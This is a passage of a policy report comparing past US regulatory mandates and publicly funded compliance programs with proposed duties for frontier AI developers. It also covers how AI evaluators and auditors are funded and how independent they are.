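Federal agencies must also analyze rules that would cost governments or private firms more than a similar threshold. They must choose the least burdensome option that achieves the rule's purpose, or explain why they did not. Independent regulatory commissions are exempt. Conditions attached to federal money usually don't count as mandates, so the act would probably not have covered EMTALA, which applies to hospitals because they take part in Medicare.

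The act has made costs more visible, and the prospect of an objection has probably led some sponsors to change their bills. But it did not stop the train-control mandate. The Congressional Budget Office counts that mandate's requirements for commuter railroads among the few enacted mandates that exceeded the act's cost threshold for governments. The act also did not stop the nursing-home rule, which failed in court and in Congress for other reasons. GAO titled its 1998 review of the act *Reform Act Has Had Little Effect on Agencies' Rulemaking Actions*.

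The definitions are also narrow. GAO reported in 2004 that only 5 of the 377 statutes enacted in 2001 and 2002 contained mandates at or above the thresholds. At least 43 other statutes imposed costs or other burdens that those affected might have considered unfunded mandates.

The act applies only to federal measures, so it does not affect the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A federal AI law might also cost too little to reach the act's threshold. If ten developers each had to spend $10 million a year on reports, tests and an audit, the total would be $100 million, half the 2024 threshold for private firms. Requiring developers to use a third of their research computing power for safety would cost more than the threshold, since it could cost Anthropic alone $4.9 billion a year. Even then, Congress would only have to look at a cost estimate before voting.

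### Why some succeeded and others did not

| Mandate | Could they raise prices? | Was the technology ready? | Was the penalty believable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control, freight railroads | Largely | No | Only near the final deadline | Met five years late |
| Train control, commuter railroads | Hardly | No | Only near the final deadline | Met up to five years late, with public help |
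| Earthquake standards | Partly | Yes, at high cost | No | Collapse standard mostly met late, 2030 standard far from met |
| Emergency care | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly met, with disputed side effects |
| Nursing-home staffing | Hardly | Yes, but staff were scarce | Never tested | Repealed before it took effect |
| Car emissions | Yes | Partly | Too severe to use | Mostly met by 1981, nitrogen oxides in the 1990s |

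Being able to raise prices seems to have made compliance much easier. Car buyers paid for catalytic converters and had no cheaper legal alternative among new cars. Nursing homes could not pass the cost on to anyone, so they fought the rule. Emergency care is a partial exception, because hospitals complied even though they could not recover the full cost. But they bore that cost one patient at a time and did not have to borrow money for a new building before they could comply.

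The effect of binding competitors equally is harder to judge, because each of these mandates applied to nearly all direct competitors. Imported cars, for example, had to meet the same standards as American ones. Equal treatment may well be necessary for a costly mandate to survive, but it was not enough to save the nursing-home rule.

Missing technology delayed compliance more than it prevented it. Railroads and carmakers both missed deadlines for equipment that was not fully developed, but eventually complied. The mandates gave suppliers a guaranteed market, and so a reason to finish the equipment. A shortage of trained people may be harder to overcome, because a mandate to hire nurses does not itself train more of them.

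Penalties could be too large as well as too small. The 1970 act allowed a fine of $10,000 for each car that broke the standard. A company that sold four million such cars would have owed $40 billion, more than General Motors' yearly revenue at the time. Carmakers could reasonably expect the government to back down rather than bankrupt them, and it did back down. Threatening to close hospitals has the same problem. Congress had more success in 2015, when it made railroads submit new schedules and install all of their equipment before they could get the last two years of an extension. A railroad that fell behind risked losing the extension, which would have been serious but survivable.

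Who imposed the duty also matters. Judges could throw out the nursing-home requirements because an agency had written them without clear authority. Congress put the train-control mandate in a statute after a crash that killed 25 people, and lawmakers who voted to repeal it would have risked blame for the next crash.

### Mandates that nobody calls unfunded

These cases understate how often unfunded mandates succeed. Carmakers have had to install seat belts since the 1960s, and builders have to put smoke alarms in new homes at their own expense. Few people call either requirement an unfunded mandate, because the cost soon became part of the price. People who use the label are usually asking for money or more time. GAO also tends to write about requirements that have run into trouble.

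Suppose legislators pass 100 safety mandates and companies meet 85 of them on time. If auditors and reporters write about all 15 failures but only five of the successes, a reader would find a failure rate of 75 percent when the true rate is 15 percent. A search for "unfunded mandates" would overstate the failure rate in much the same way.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because legislators reject many duties that look unaffordable, and nobody can observe whether companies would have met them. The mandates that become law are probably easier to meet than the ones that don't. The table's six cases can suggest why mandates succeed or fail, but they can't be used to estimate a new one's odds of success.

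### How frontier developers compare

Frontier developers are in a better position to provide reports, tests and audits than any of these industries were to meet their mandates. A $10 million program is a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue, while the train-control equipment cost railroads almost as much as they invest in a year. Developers would not need to raise prices to pay for such a program, and they already know how to write safety frameworks and run many of the tests.

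Auditors may be scarce, however. All large developers covered by the Illinois act need their first audit in 2028, and few firms have experience with this kind of work. Small railroads faced a similar shortage of equipment vendors. If a handful of auditors have to serve every developer, they will probably charge high fees and do superficial audits, and developers will probably request an extension.

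The most expensive AI measures look more like train control or the 2030 hospital standard. Nobody has a finished method for protecting model weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services, or a reliable test for well-hidden abilities. Developers can raise prices less freely than carmakers could, because customers can switch to cheaper open models, some from developers that American law may not reach. The car standards avoided this problem by applying to every new car sold in the country, but a similar rule would be harder to enforce on open models because anyone can download them, whereas foreign cars have to arrive at a port.

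Current penalties are closer to the railroads' $25,000 than to the carmakers' $10,000 per car. The highest fine for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is $3 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 20 minutes at its run rate of $81 billion. A fine that size can still affect whether a developer complies with a cheap requirement, especially if the developer commits several violations or fears the publicity. It would hardly influence a decision about a pause that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

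A threat to shut down an AI developer is more believable than a threat to shut down a hospital, because most of the developer's customers could switch to a competitor. The threat would become less believable if hospitals, banks or the military came to depend on one company's models, and that company could then bargain for deadline extensions as the railroads did.

Long extensions would also do more harm in AI. Trains changed little between 2015 and 2020, so automatic brakes installed five years late work as well now as they would have if installed on time. But AI models go out of date within months. If a safeguard arrived five years late, developers would have replaced the models it was meant for many times over, and any harm from a stolen or misused model would already have happened. Legislators who expect delays could impose weaker interim limits that begin on time, as the car standards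 did.

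## What happened when mandates came with public money

The closest American precedent for making companies' duties depend on public funding is the wiretap law mentioned earlier, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994. The government has also helped pay for removing Chinese equipment from telephone networks, testing medicines in children and strengthening cockpit doors, on different terms in each case.

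### Wiretaps on old telephone equipment

New technology had made telephone calls harder to tap. CALEA required telephone companies to be able to intercept calls and send them to the police under a court order, and gave them four years to comply.

For equipment installed after January 1, 1995, the companies generally had to pay. For older equipment, the government could agree to pay all reasonable costs. If a company asked for payment and the government did not agree, the old equipment counted as compliant until the company replaced or significantly upgraded it. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* barred courts from making the company modify it sooner.

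Congress authorized $500 million for the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, but still had to appropriate the money. GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996) found that by April 1996 the FBI, which ran the program, had not paid any company or finished writing its requirements. Almost all of the $500 million eventually arrived, but about 80 percent came in fiscal years 2000 and 2001, after the original deadline, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006).

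The FBI spent about $450 million of the public money on software licenses from equipment manufacturers. It expected to get a better price by buying for the whole country, and telephone companies could then use the wiretap software for free. But the companies still had to activate it and train their staff, which the licenses didn't cover. The manufacturers also refused to provide adequate cost data, so the auditors could not tell whether the FBI had paid too much.

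More than nine years after the act passed, the FBI had agreed to pay only one company for activating the software, in the Salt Lake City area before the 2002 Winter Olympics. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) reports that cost estimates from just three companies totaled more than the entire $500 million. Another company later asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified.

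In 2005 the FBI finally settled with Verizon and BellSouth. It paid them $4.5 million to activate the software on 1,825 switches (the machines that route calls), or about $2,500 per switch. Two other companies put their own costs at roughly $24,000 and $33,000 per switch. Networks differ, so these figures are not directly comparable, but the gap helps explain why negotiations took so long, since a company that could legally wait had little reason to accept a low offer.

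In the 2006 audit, the inspector general asked five companies with fixed-line networks how many of their switches complied. All 1,285 newer switches complied, but only 1,624 of the 4,135 older ones (39 percent) did. One company had made all 300 of its newer switches compliant and none of its 1,900 older ones. Companies that had not finished said they were waiting for the FBI's money. The older switches may also have been harder to upgrade, but the difference is what one would expect from a law that excused older switches.

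These figures came from the companies themselves. The FBI thought only 10 to 20 percent of fixed-line switches complied, and the auditors concluded that nobody knew the true share because companies did not have to report it. A later FBI survey found that 1,530 of 3,858 switches could not produce a compliant wiretap. On 1,210 of those, the software was already active but staff did not know how to use it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008).

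The 2006 audit attributes the delay mostly to the slow development of technical standards and the lawsuits over them. These problems also affected newer equipment, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, repeatedly extended the deadline for that equipment, in some cases to 2006. But the funding condition kept the older switches exempt even after the standards were settled.

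By then fixed-line switches mattered less for wiretapping, because portable devices such as cell phones accounted for 88 percent of the wiretaps that courts authorized in 2004. The auditors therefore urged the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on fixed lines. In 2007 Congress took back more than $40 million, which ended the FBI's plans to pay any more fixed-line companies. Those companies could then leave their older switches unchanged until they replaced or upgraded them.

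The public also paid through police wiretap fees. Departments paid about $250 for a traditional wiretap but about $2,200 for one with the new features, and one company told the auditors that it was recovering equipment costs through these fees. Of the 82 agencies that told the auditors they used electronic surveillance, 31 said the fees limited how many wiretaps they conducted.

A similar exemption in an AI law would do little harm if it covered only existing models, because developers replace those within months. It would matter much more for data centers. If a security rule exempted existing data centers until the government paid to protect them, they might stay vulnerable for many years, and developers would have a reason to put off any upgrade large enough to end the exemption.

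### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Congress made a larger promise in 2020, when it told the FCC to reimburse small telephone and internet companies for replacing equipment that threatened national security, mainly equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC later approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

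The money therefore covered 38 percent of the approved costs. The FCC offered companies with up to two million customers about 40 percent of their costs and turned down Level 3 Communications, which did not qualify for priority.

Suppose a rural company has $5 million in yearly revenue and needs $10 million to replace its equipment. If the FCC pays $4 million, the company has to cover the other $6 million. Borrowing that over ten years at 8 percent would cost about $890,000 a year, or 18 percent of its revenue, for equipment that may not bring in any new customers. The company could instead replace only 40 percent of its network, but then it would have to run two kinds of equipment, and a spy could still use the old equipment.

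Many companies began the work but did not finish it. From January 2023 onward, the FCC repeatedly told Congress that a lack of money was preventing them from finishing. In *Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation*, Geoffrey Starks, then an FCC commissioner, recalls that he had also stressed that nobody could finish the job without full funding.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The agency borrowed all of it in March 2025 and raised each priority company's allocation to 100 percent of its original approved estimate. Level 3 got what was left, just under 30 percent of its estimate. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money wireless companies bid in an auction of radio frequencies. The public still gave up auction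 revenue that the government could have spent on something else.

The priority companies had one year to finish from the first payment of the new money, on May 8, 2025. By mid-June 2026, they had certified removing the equipment for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42 percent. The FCC had given most of the others more time. In about 35 percent of the 80 most recent progress reports, companies mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment, and in smaller shares they mentioned worker shortages, bad weather or slow permits. Lack of funding was no longer among the main problems, though some companies complained that prices had risen since they applied. If the rural company's bill had grown from $10 million to $11 million, full payment of the original estimate would leave it $1 million short.

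By May 29, 2026, the FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had provided in 2020. Some companies may have used up their shares while others had hardly started. But the low total suggests that the shortage hurt mostly by making companies uncertain about future funding. A company that can count on only $4 million is unlikely to sign a $10 million contract, so it may not even spend the $4 million.

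The FCC has been careful with the money. It reports that less than 0.1 percent of payments were improper, and it refused two requests for more time because the companies had not shown why they needed it. Checking 57,743 claims takes work, but it makes large overpayments less likely than they were when the FBI bought software at prices nobody could verify.

### Testing medicines in children

Drug companies once did little research on children. According to GAO's *Pediatric Research* (2011), researchers found in 1999 that 81 percent of the products children used lacked enough information about pediatric use. Doctors therefore risked giving children the wrong dose or a drug that did not work.

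In 1997 Congress created a reward for companies that test a drug in children at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They get six more months without competition from cheaper generic copies. In 1999 the FDA also began to require these tests for certain products. A federal court struck down that rule in 2002, but Congress put much of it into law the next year. The reward and the requirement have operated side by side since then.

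The reward needs no appropriation, because patients, insurers and government health programs pay for it through higher drug prices. GAO compared the results from September 2007 to June 2010.

| | Requirement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Products studied | 80 | 50 |
| Products covered | New drugs and biological products, and new uses, doses or forms of existing ones | Mostly drugs that still had protection from generic competition |
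| Can the company refuse? | Only if the FDA waives or postpones the study | Yes |
| Who pays at first | The company | Buyers, through higher prices |

The requirement produced more studies without giving companies extra months of high prices, but it had many exceptions. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report Finds the BPCA and PREA to be an Ongoing Success* (2011) notes that only 80 of the 449 applications an FDA committee had reviewed contained studies in children. The agency granted 237 waivers and 131 postponements. Many of these were probably justified, since some diseases affect too few children for a useful trial. The FDA could not provide information about some other applications, so nobody knew exactly how well companies were complying.

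The Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* records that lawmakers asked in 2007 why they should reward studies that the FDA could require. One answer is that the requirement covered only the uses a company wanted to sell the product for. The reward could also apply to drugs already on the market, even if the company was not seeking any new approval.

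But companies could turn the reward down. From 2002 to 2005 they agreed to 173 of the FDA's 214 requests for studies, according to GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007). Of the drugs that companies declined to study, the FDA referred nine to a foundation that could pay for the studies, but the foundation had funded none by the end of 2005. Companies told GAO that they had little financial reason to study drugs that had already lost their protection.

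Many companies accepted. By May 2008 the reward had led to more than 300 studies and 148 changes to drug labels, as *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports. A company gets the extra six months even if the study shows that the drug does not work in children, which makes sense because doctors need to know that too.

### Why the reward overpays some companies

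The value of the extra six months depends on a drug's sales, not on the cost of the study. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) covers four cancer drugs. Companies spent an average of $39 million per drug on the trials, including the cost of capital, and earned an average of $309 million in extra revenue. That revenue was $42 million for one drug and $741 million for another.

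Sarpatwari and colleagues assume that generic copies would otherwise have taken 55 percent of sales during those six months. A drug with yearly sales of S therefore gains about 0.55 × S/2, or 0.275S, in revenue. Ignoring manufacturing costs, a $39 million set of trials pays for itself once yearly sales reach about $142 million. The same trials would bring in $550 million for a drug with $2 billion in yearly sales, but less than $14 million for one with $50 million.

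Four drugs are a small sample, and only one of them won approval for use in children. But earlier research reached similar conclusions. RAPS's *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh* reports a median net return of $176 million, or 680 percent of the company's investment, in a broader study. A 2007 study by Li and colleagues, described in *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, found that the reward overpaid companies for best-selling drugs but could leave them with a loss on others. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Policymakers weigh incentives*, Duke University researchers found only modest returns for most companies.

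Buyers bear these costs whether or not they have children. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* cites a study estimating that a six-month extension for three classes of drugs cost Utah's Medicaid program $2.2 million over 18 months and would cost about $430 million nationally. Critics have proposed replacing the extension with a fixed award for each study or direct government funding of the research. KEI (2023), a campaign group, wants the FDA to estimate what a study would cost and what the extension would cost the public before it asks a company to do the study.

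Rewards for AI safety could create a similar windfall. Suppose a government rewarded any developer that completed a $10 million program of reports, tests and an audit, perhaps with priority in government contracts, and the reward was worth 0.1 percent of the developer's revenue. Anthropic would gain $81 million at its October run rate, about eight times the program's cost. A developer with $500 million in revenue would gain only $500,000 and might not take part. A fixed payment of $10 million would give both developers the same reason to do the work, although it would still pay Anthropic for something it could easily afford.

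### Stronger cockpit doors

After hijackers seized four airliners on September 11, 2001, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set new security standards for cockpits. All US airlines fitted temporary bars to their cockpit doors within months. In January 2002 the FAA issued a rule giving airlines until April 9, 2003, to install doors that could withstand intruders, bullets and grenade fragments, according to Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates*.

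The FAA expected each door to cost $12,000 to $17,000, including installation. Airlines estimated $20,000 to $26,000 for smaller jets. Both estimates were too low. Flight International reported that airlines paid $23,000 to $55,000, depending on the aircraft and manufacturer.

The doors also had to let air through if the cabin suddenly lost pressure, which made them hard to design. In the second half of 2002, manufacturers still needed approval for many models, and critics called the deadline unrealistic, as Walker reported. American Airlines asked for three more months for 15 of its planes, and AirTran also wanted more time. The FAA refused both requests, according to Aviation Week's *No Dice*.

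The FAA announced that every airline had met the deadline. About 10,000 aircraft had new doors, including 5,800 in the United States. Cargo airlines had easier terms. The FAA's *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005) explains that operators of large cargo planes had until October 2003 and could use approved security procedures instead of installing a new door.

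The airlines did most of the cockpit door work before they were paid. Aviation Week's *Cockpit Door Reimbursements Slow, Uncertain* reports that shortly before the deadline, lawmakers worried that reimbursements were arriving too slowly. US airlines received $97 million in April 2003, after meeting the deadline, and another $100 million later, according to Business Travel News' *TSA Grants Airlines $100 Million For Cockpit Door Fortification*. The $197 million total was about $34,000 per US aircraft, which probably covered most of the direct cost.

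Foreign airlines got none of this money, but they also met the deadline, fitting the same doors to about 4,200 aircraft that could fly to the United States. Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline* says that the FAA inspected foreign aircraft at random and could restrict the flights of airlines that did not comply. Some foreign airlines may have had help from their own governments, but they are still the best evidence in the four cases of what companies do without American money.

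### Did the money cause compliance?

| Measure | When companies were paid | Progress | Public cost | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps on old equipment | Free software from 1998, some activation costs from 2006 | 39 percent of old switches at five companies after 11 years | More than $450 million | Unknown, because manufacturers would not show their costs |
| Removing Chinese equipment | Partial funding first, the rest from 2025 | 42 percent of priority applications after six years | Up to $4.98 billion | Probably small |
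| Testing medicines in children | After the studies, through higher prices | 254 drugs rewarded from 2002 to 2023 | No full total, but $1.2 billion for four cancer drugs | Large for best-selling drugs |
| Cockpit doors | Mostly after installation | All passenger aircraft in 15 months | $197 million | Probably paid for work airlines would have done anyway |

The results are almost the reverse of what we would expect if public money were the main cause of compliance. Airlines acted fastest, although most of their public money came late and foreign airlines got none. Telephone companies did not have to modify their old switches until the government agreed to pay, and most of those switches at the five companies in the 2006 audit still did not comply.

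The difference in cost explains part of this. A new door cost tens of thousands of dollars on an aircraft worth millions, and an airline that didn't install one could not carry passengers to or from American airports. Replacing a rural network could cost more than a small company earned in a year. The doors were also a single product, while the telephone companies had to wait for technical standards and make software work across thousands of switches.

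For the old telephone switches, money did cause compliance, because the law had made funding a condition of the work and so removed almost every other reason to act. BellSouth had waited years to activate the software on its switches, but finished within about five months of signing its agreement with the FBI, at a cost to the government of only $1.6 million.

The Huawei and ZTE program makes a better case for public funding. Many small companies had bought the equipment before the government told them to remove it, and they needed public money because they could not have borrowed the full cost. Money alone was not enough, though, since more than half of the priority applications were still unfinished a year after full funding arrived.

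The reward for testing drugs in children appears to have led to many studies, since companies had done so few before it existed. It is harder to say how many it still causes, because a company that must run a study anyway might do most of the same work without the reward of six more months of high prices.

### What partial funding does to a duty

A simple model shows when a partial payment changes what a company does. Say a measure costs C and the government pays a share f. The company gains v from the measure itself, for instance because the new equipment works better, and expects to lose P in penalties and lost business if it refuses. It complies if

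(1 − f)C ≤ v + P.

For the rural company, C is $10 million. Suppose the new equipment is worth $2 million to it.

| Expected loss from refusing | No public money | 40 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| $6 million | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| $9 million | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The 40 percent payment changes the decision only in the middle row. It isn't enough to make the company comply when the penalty is weak. If the penalty is strong, the company would have complied anyway, so the payment doesn't make anyone safer, though it may still be fair to a company that bought the equipment legally. Cockpit doors probably belong in the bottom row, at least for large airlines, because a plane without a new door could not earn money on American routes.

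Partial funding can also weaken the penalty for not complying. A regulator can hardly punish a company for failing to finish work that the government promised to fund and then funded at 40 percent. The law on Chinese equipment even lets the FCC extend the deadline when the delay is not the company's fault. Suppose the required work costs a company $10 million and brings it $2 million in benefits. The penalty for refusing is $9 million if the work is unfunded, but only $3 million if the government has paid 40 percent of the cost. Without public money, the company would comply, because the $10 million cost is less than the $11 million it would lose in penalties and benefits by refusing. With partial funding it would refuse, because its remaining $6 million cost is more than the $5 million it would lose.

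A company can also gain by waiting if it expects more money later. If the rural company thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress will add the missing $6 million next year, but only for work not yet done, it gains $3 million on average by waiting. A promise to reimburse companies that finish early removes this incentive. The cockpit-door program came close to that arrangement. It set a fixed deadline, accepted few excuses and made most payments afterwards.

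The same problem could arise with AI security. If a state paid 40 percent of a $100 million upgrade against foreign spies, the developer would still have to pay $60 million. The largest fine in New York or Illinois is $3 million per violation, so the subsidy would matter only if the developer already valued the protection at almost $60 million. Leading developers may value it at more than that, since a thief could take their most valuable asset, but they might then buy it without the subsidy.

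## Who pays regulators and auditors, and whether it compromises them

A safety law also needs people to check whether companies follow it, and someone has to pay them. Taxpayers can pay through the government's budget, or the industry can pay through a levy. A company can also hire its own auditor, as the Illinois act requires. Each arrangement lets someone put pressure on the overseer. Politicians can cut an agency's budget or dismiss its head, companies can lobby for a smaller levy, and a company can replace an auditor it finds too critical.

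### Evaluators that taxpayers fund

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models, often before their release. It reports funding of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

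Official documents roughly confirm this. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million to CAISI, so the $10 million is a ceiling. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11.0 million, which means the UK institute has eight or nine times as much money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the ratio as almost six, possibly because it compared pounds with dollars without converting them.

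The Trump administration has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget in fiscal year 2027. NIST's budget office puts the new total at $28.0 million, while the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives $27 million, probably because it leaves out about $1 million of routine adjustments. Representative Jay Obernolte has a bill that would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year, but he said at the July hearing covered by FedScoop that the real need would be closer to $100 million. He had earlier proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

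Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law kept military construction largely at 2026 levels until December 11, and CAISI probably began the year on similar terms.

The extra £120 million that the UK government announced for the institute in October is almost twice its current annual budget, though HM Treasury did not specify how many years the money has to last. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, notes in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for an increase. Companies rarely lobby for a better-funded overseer, but taxpayers fund this one, and it has no power to fine a developer or stop a release.

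The institute is publicly funded but still depends partly on AI companies. Its relationships with them are voluntary, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, so a developer that disliked one report could refuse to share its next model. The government's new £100 million biosecurity laboratory will depend on companies too, through the model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier. The laboratory will not judge those companies, so the conflict of interest is small, but the laboratory may find it hard to work without their models.

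### Political control without a budget cut

Taxpayer funding also leaves an evaluator exposed to the government of the day. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

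CAISI's budget hardly changed during this time. The administration influenced CAISI through appointments and decisions about publication, so guaranteed funding would not have protected it. Its staff kept testing models, but the public could no longer read the results.

Both governments have also changed what their evaluators are for. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the new name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A few months later the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI. Obernolte, who plans to introduce a bill to establish CAISI permanently, called it "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently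 Establish CAISI*). His bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to vote on its budget every year.

### New York's levy

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The department must charge large frontier developers for all the office's direct and indirect costs "in pro rata shares."

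The act does not specify what each developer's share of the levy should be proportional to. The office can write rules to implement the act, so it may have to choose a formula itself.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $2.5 million | $7 million |
| $20 billion | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| $9 billion | $2.5 million | $900,000 |
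| $1 billion | $2.5 million | $100,000 |

Equal shares would cost the smallest developer 0.25 percent of its revenue, 70 times the rate for the largest one. Shares based on revenue would cost every developer 0.01 percent. But the office would have to decide whether to count the revenue of affiliated companies, as the act does when it defines a large developer. If it did, a developer that belonged to a large advertising or retail group might pay most of the total, even if its models needed no more supervision than other developers' models.

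A developer cannot punish the office by withholding money. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. If it pays late, the office can hold a hearing and impose a penalty equal to the amount owed. Developers also have no formal say in whom the office hires or what it investigates.

Developers can still lobby the governor and the legislature, which controls state spending even when the money comes from a levy. A larger office means a larger bill, so they have a financial reason to want it small. But the levy does not depend on how many incidents a developer reports, so it gives nobody a reason to hide one. Illinois has a similar levy for the cost of administering its act, and adds an audit that developers pay for separately.

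### Auditors that companies choose

Illinois legislators approved the audit requirement by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes each deviation and recommends improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

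These rules make it harder to hide a bad report, but they do not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the next year. Repeatedly skipping the audit can bring a fine of up to $3 million, while changing auditors carries no penalty.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, addressed auditors' qualifications. The version of AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 would have required auditors to register with the state and pay a fee, and would have barred them from taking a job with a company soon after auditing it. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Neither version set aside public money for audits. SB 53, another California measure, does not require an audit, so it is not settled who would pay for one there.

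It is also not settled who will pay the external auditors under the White House accord. The companies presumably will, since the accord is voluntary and does not appear to come with public money. A company could drop an auditor, or the whole commitment, without breaking the law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies and see far more than an auditor who visits once a year. Neither company appears to have said publicly who will pay the evaluators or who could remove them. Amodei recommends METR, a nonprofit in California that measures what AI models can do. METR relies on donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. The column in Mint mentions doubts about METR's independence and proposes the AI Security Institute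 instead. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the columnist that there should be a range of evaluators and the institute would be a good candidate.

A company that hosts an embedded evaluator controls the building, the computer accounts and the confidentiality agreement, no matter who pays the evaluator. Even an evaluator with a secure salary can do little if the company can revoke their access after a critical report.

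Donors also provide money. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, campaigns for independent audits and develops standards for them. When it launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and could gain business if audits became common. Brundage presents the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. The donations could create a conflict of interest if AVERI judged those employees' companies, but individual employees have much less influence than a company that pays for the whole audit.

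Brundage also expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI companies or businesses that depend on AI. An insurer has a better reason than the developer to want an honest audit, because the insurer pays when something goes wrong. This works for losses that insurers are willing to cover, but it would do little about a catastrophe, a risk they would probably exclude or cap.

| Overseer | Who pays | Who chooses the overseer | Who can end the arrangement |
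|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Government | Government, though companies can refuse access |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | Administration | Administration or Congress |
| New York's AI office | Large frontier developers, by law | State | State |
| Illinois auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer can switch auditors but must have one |
| White House accord auditor | Not settled, presumably the company | Not settled, presumably the company | Company |
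| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | Company |

Industry money pays both New York's office and the Illinois auditor, but a developer can replace only the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this control matters comes from pollution audits in India. In the state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator in 473 factories.

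About half of the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit. Engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of these factories, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

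Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent engineers who took measurements for the researchers found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference.

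The factories then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the plants that had polluted the most. The state regulator later adopted random assignment.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements or the bonus. A simple calculation shows why more than one of these changes could have been enough by itself. Suppose an AI auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years, so the contract is worth $2 million. If an honest, critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $1 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in lost business, the lenient report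 costs only $500,000 on average.

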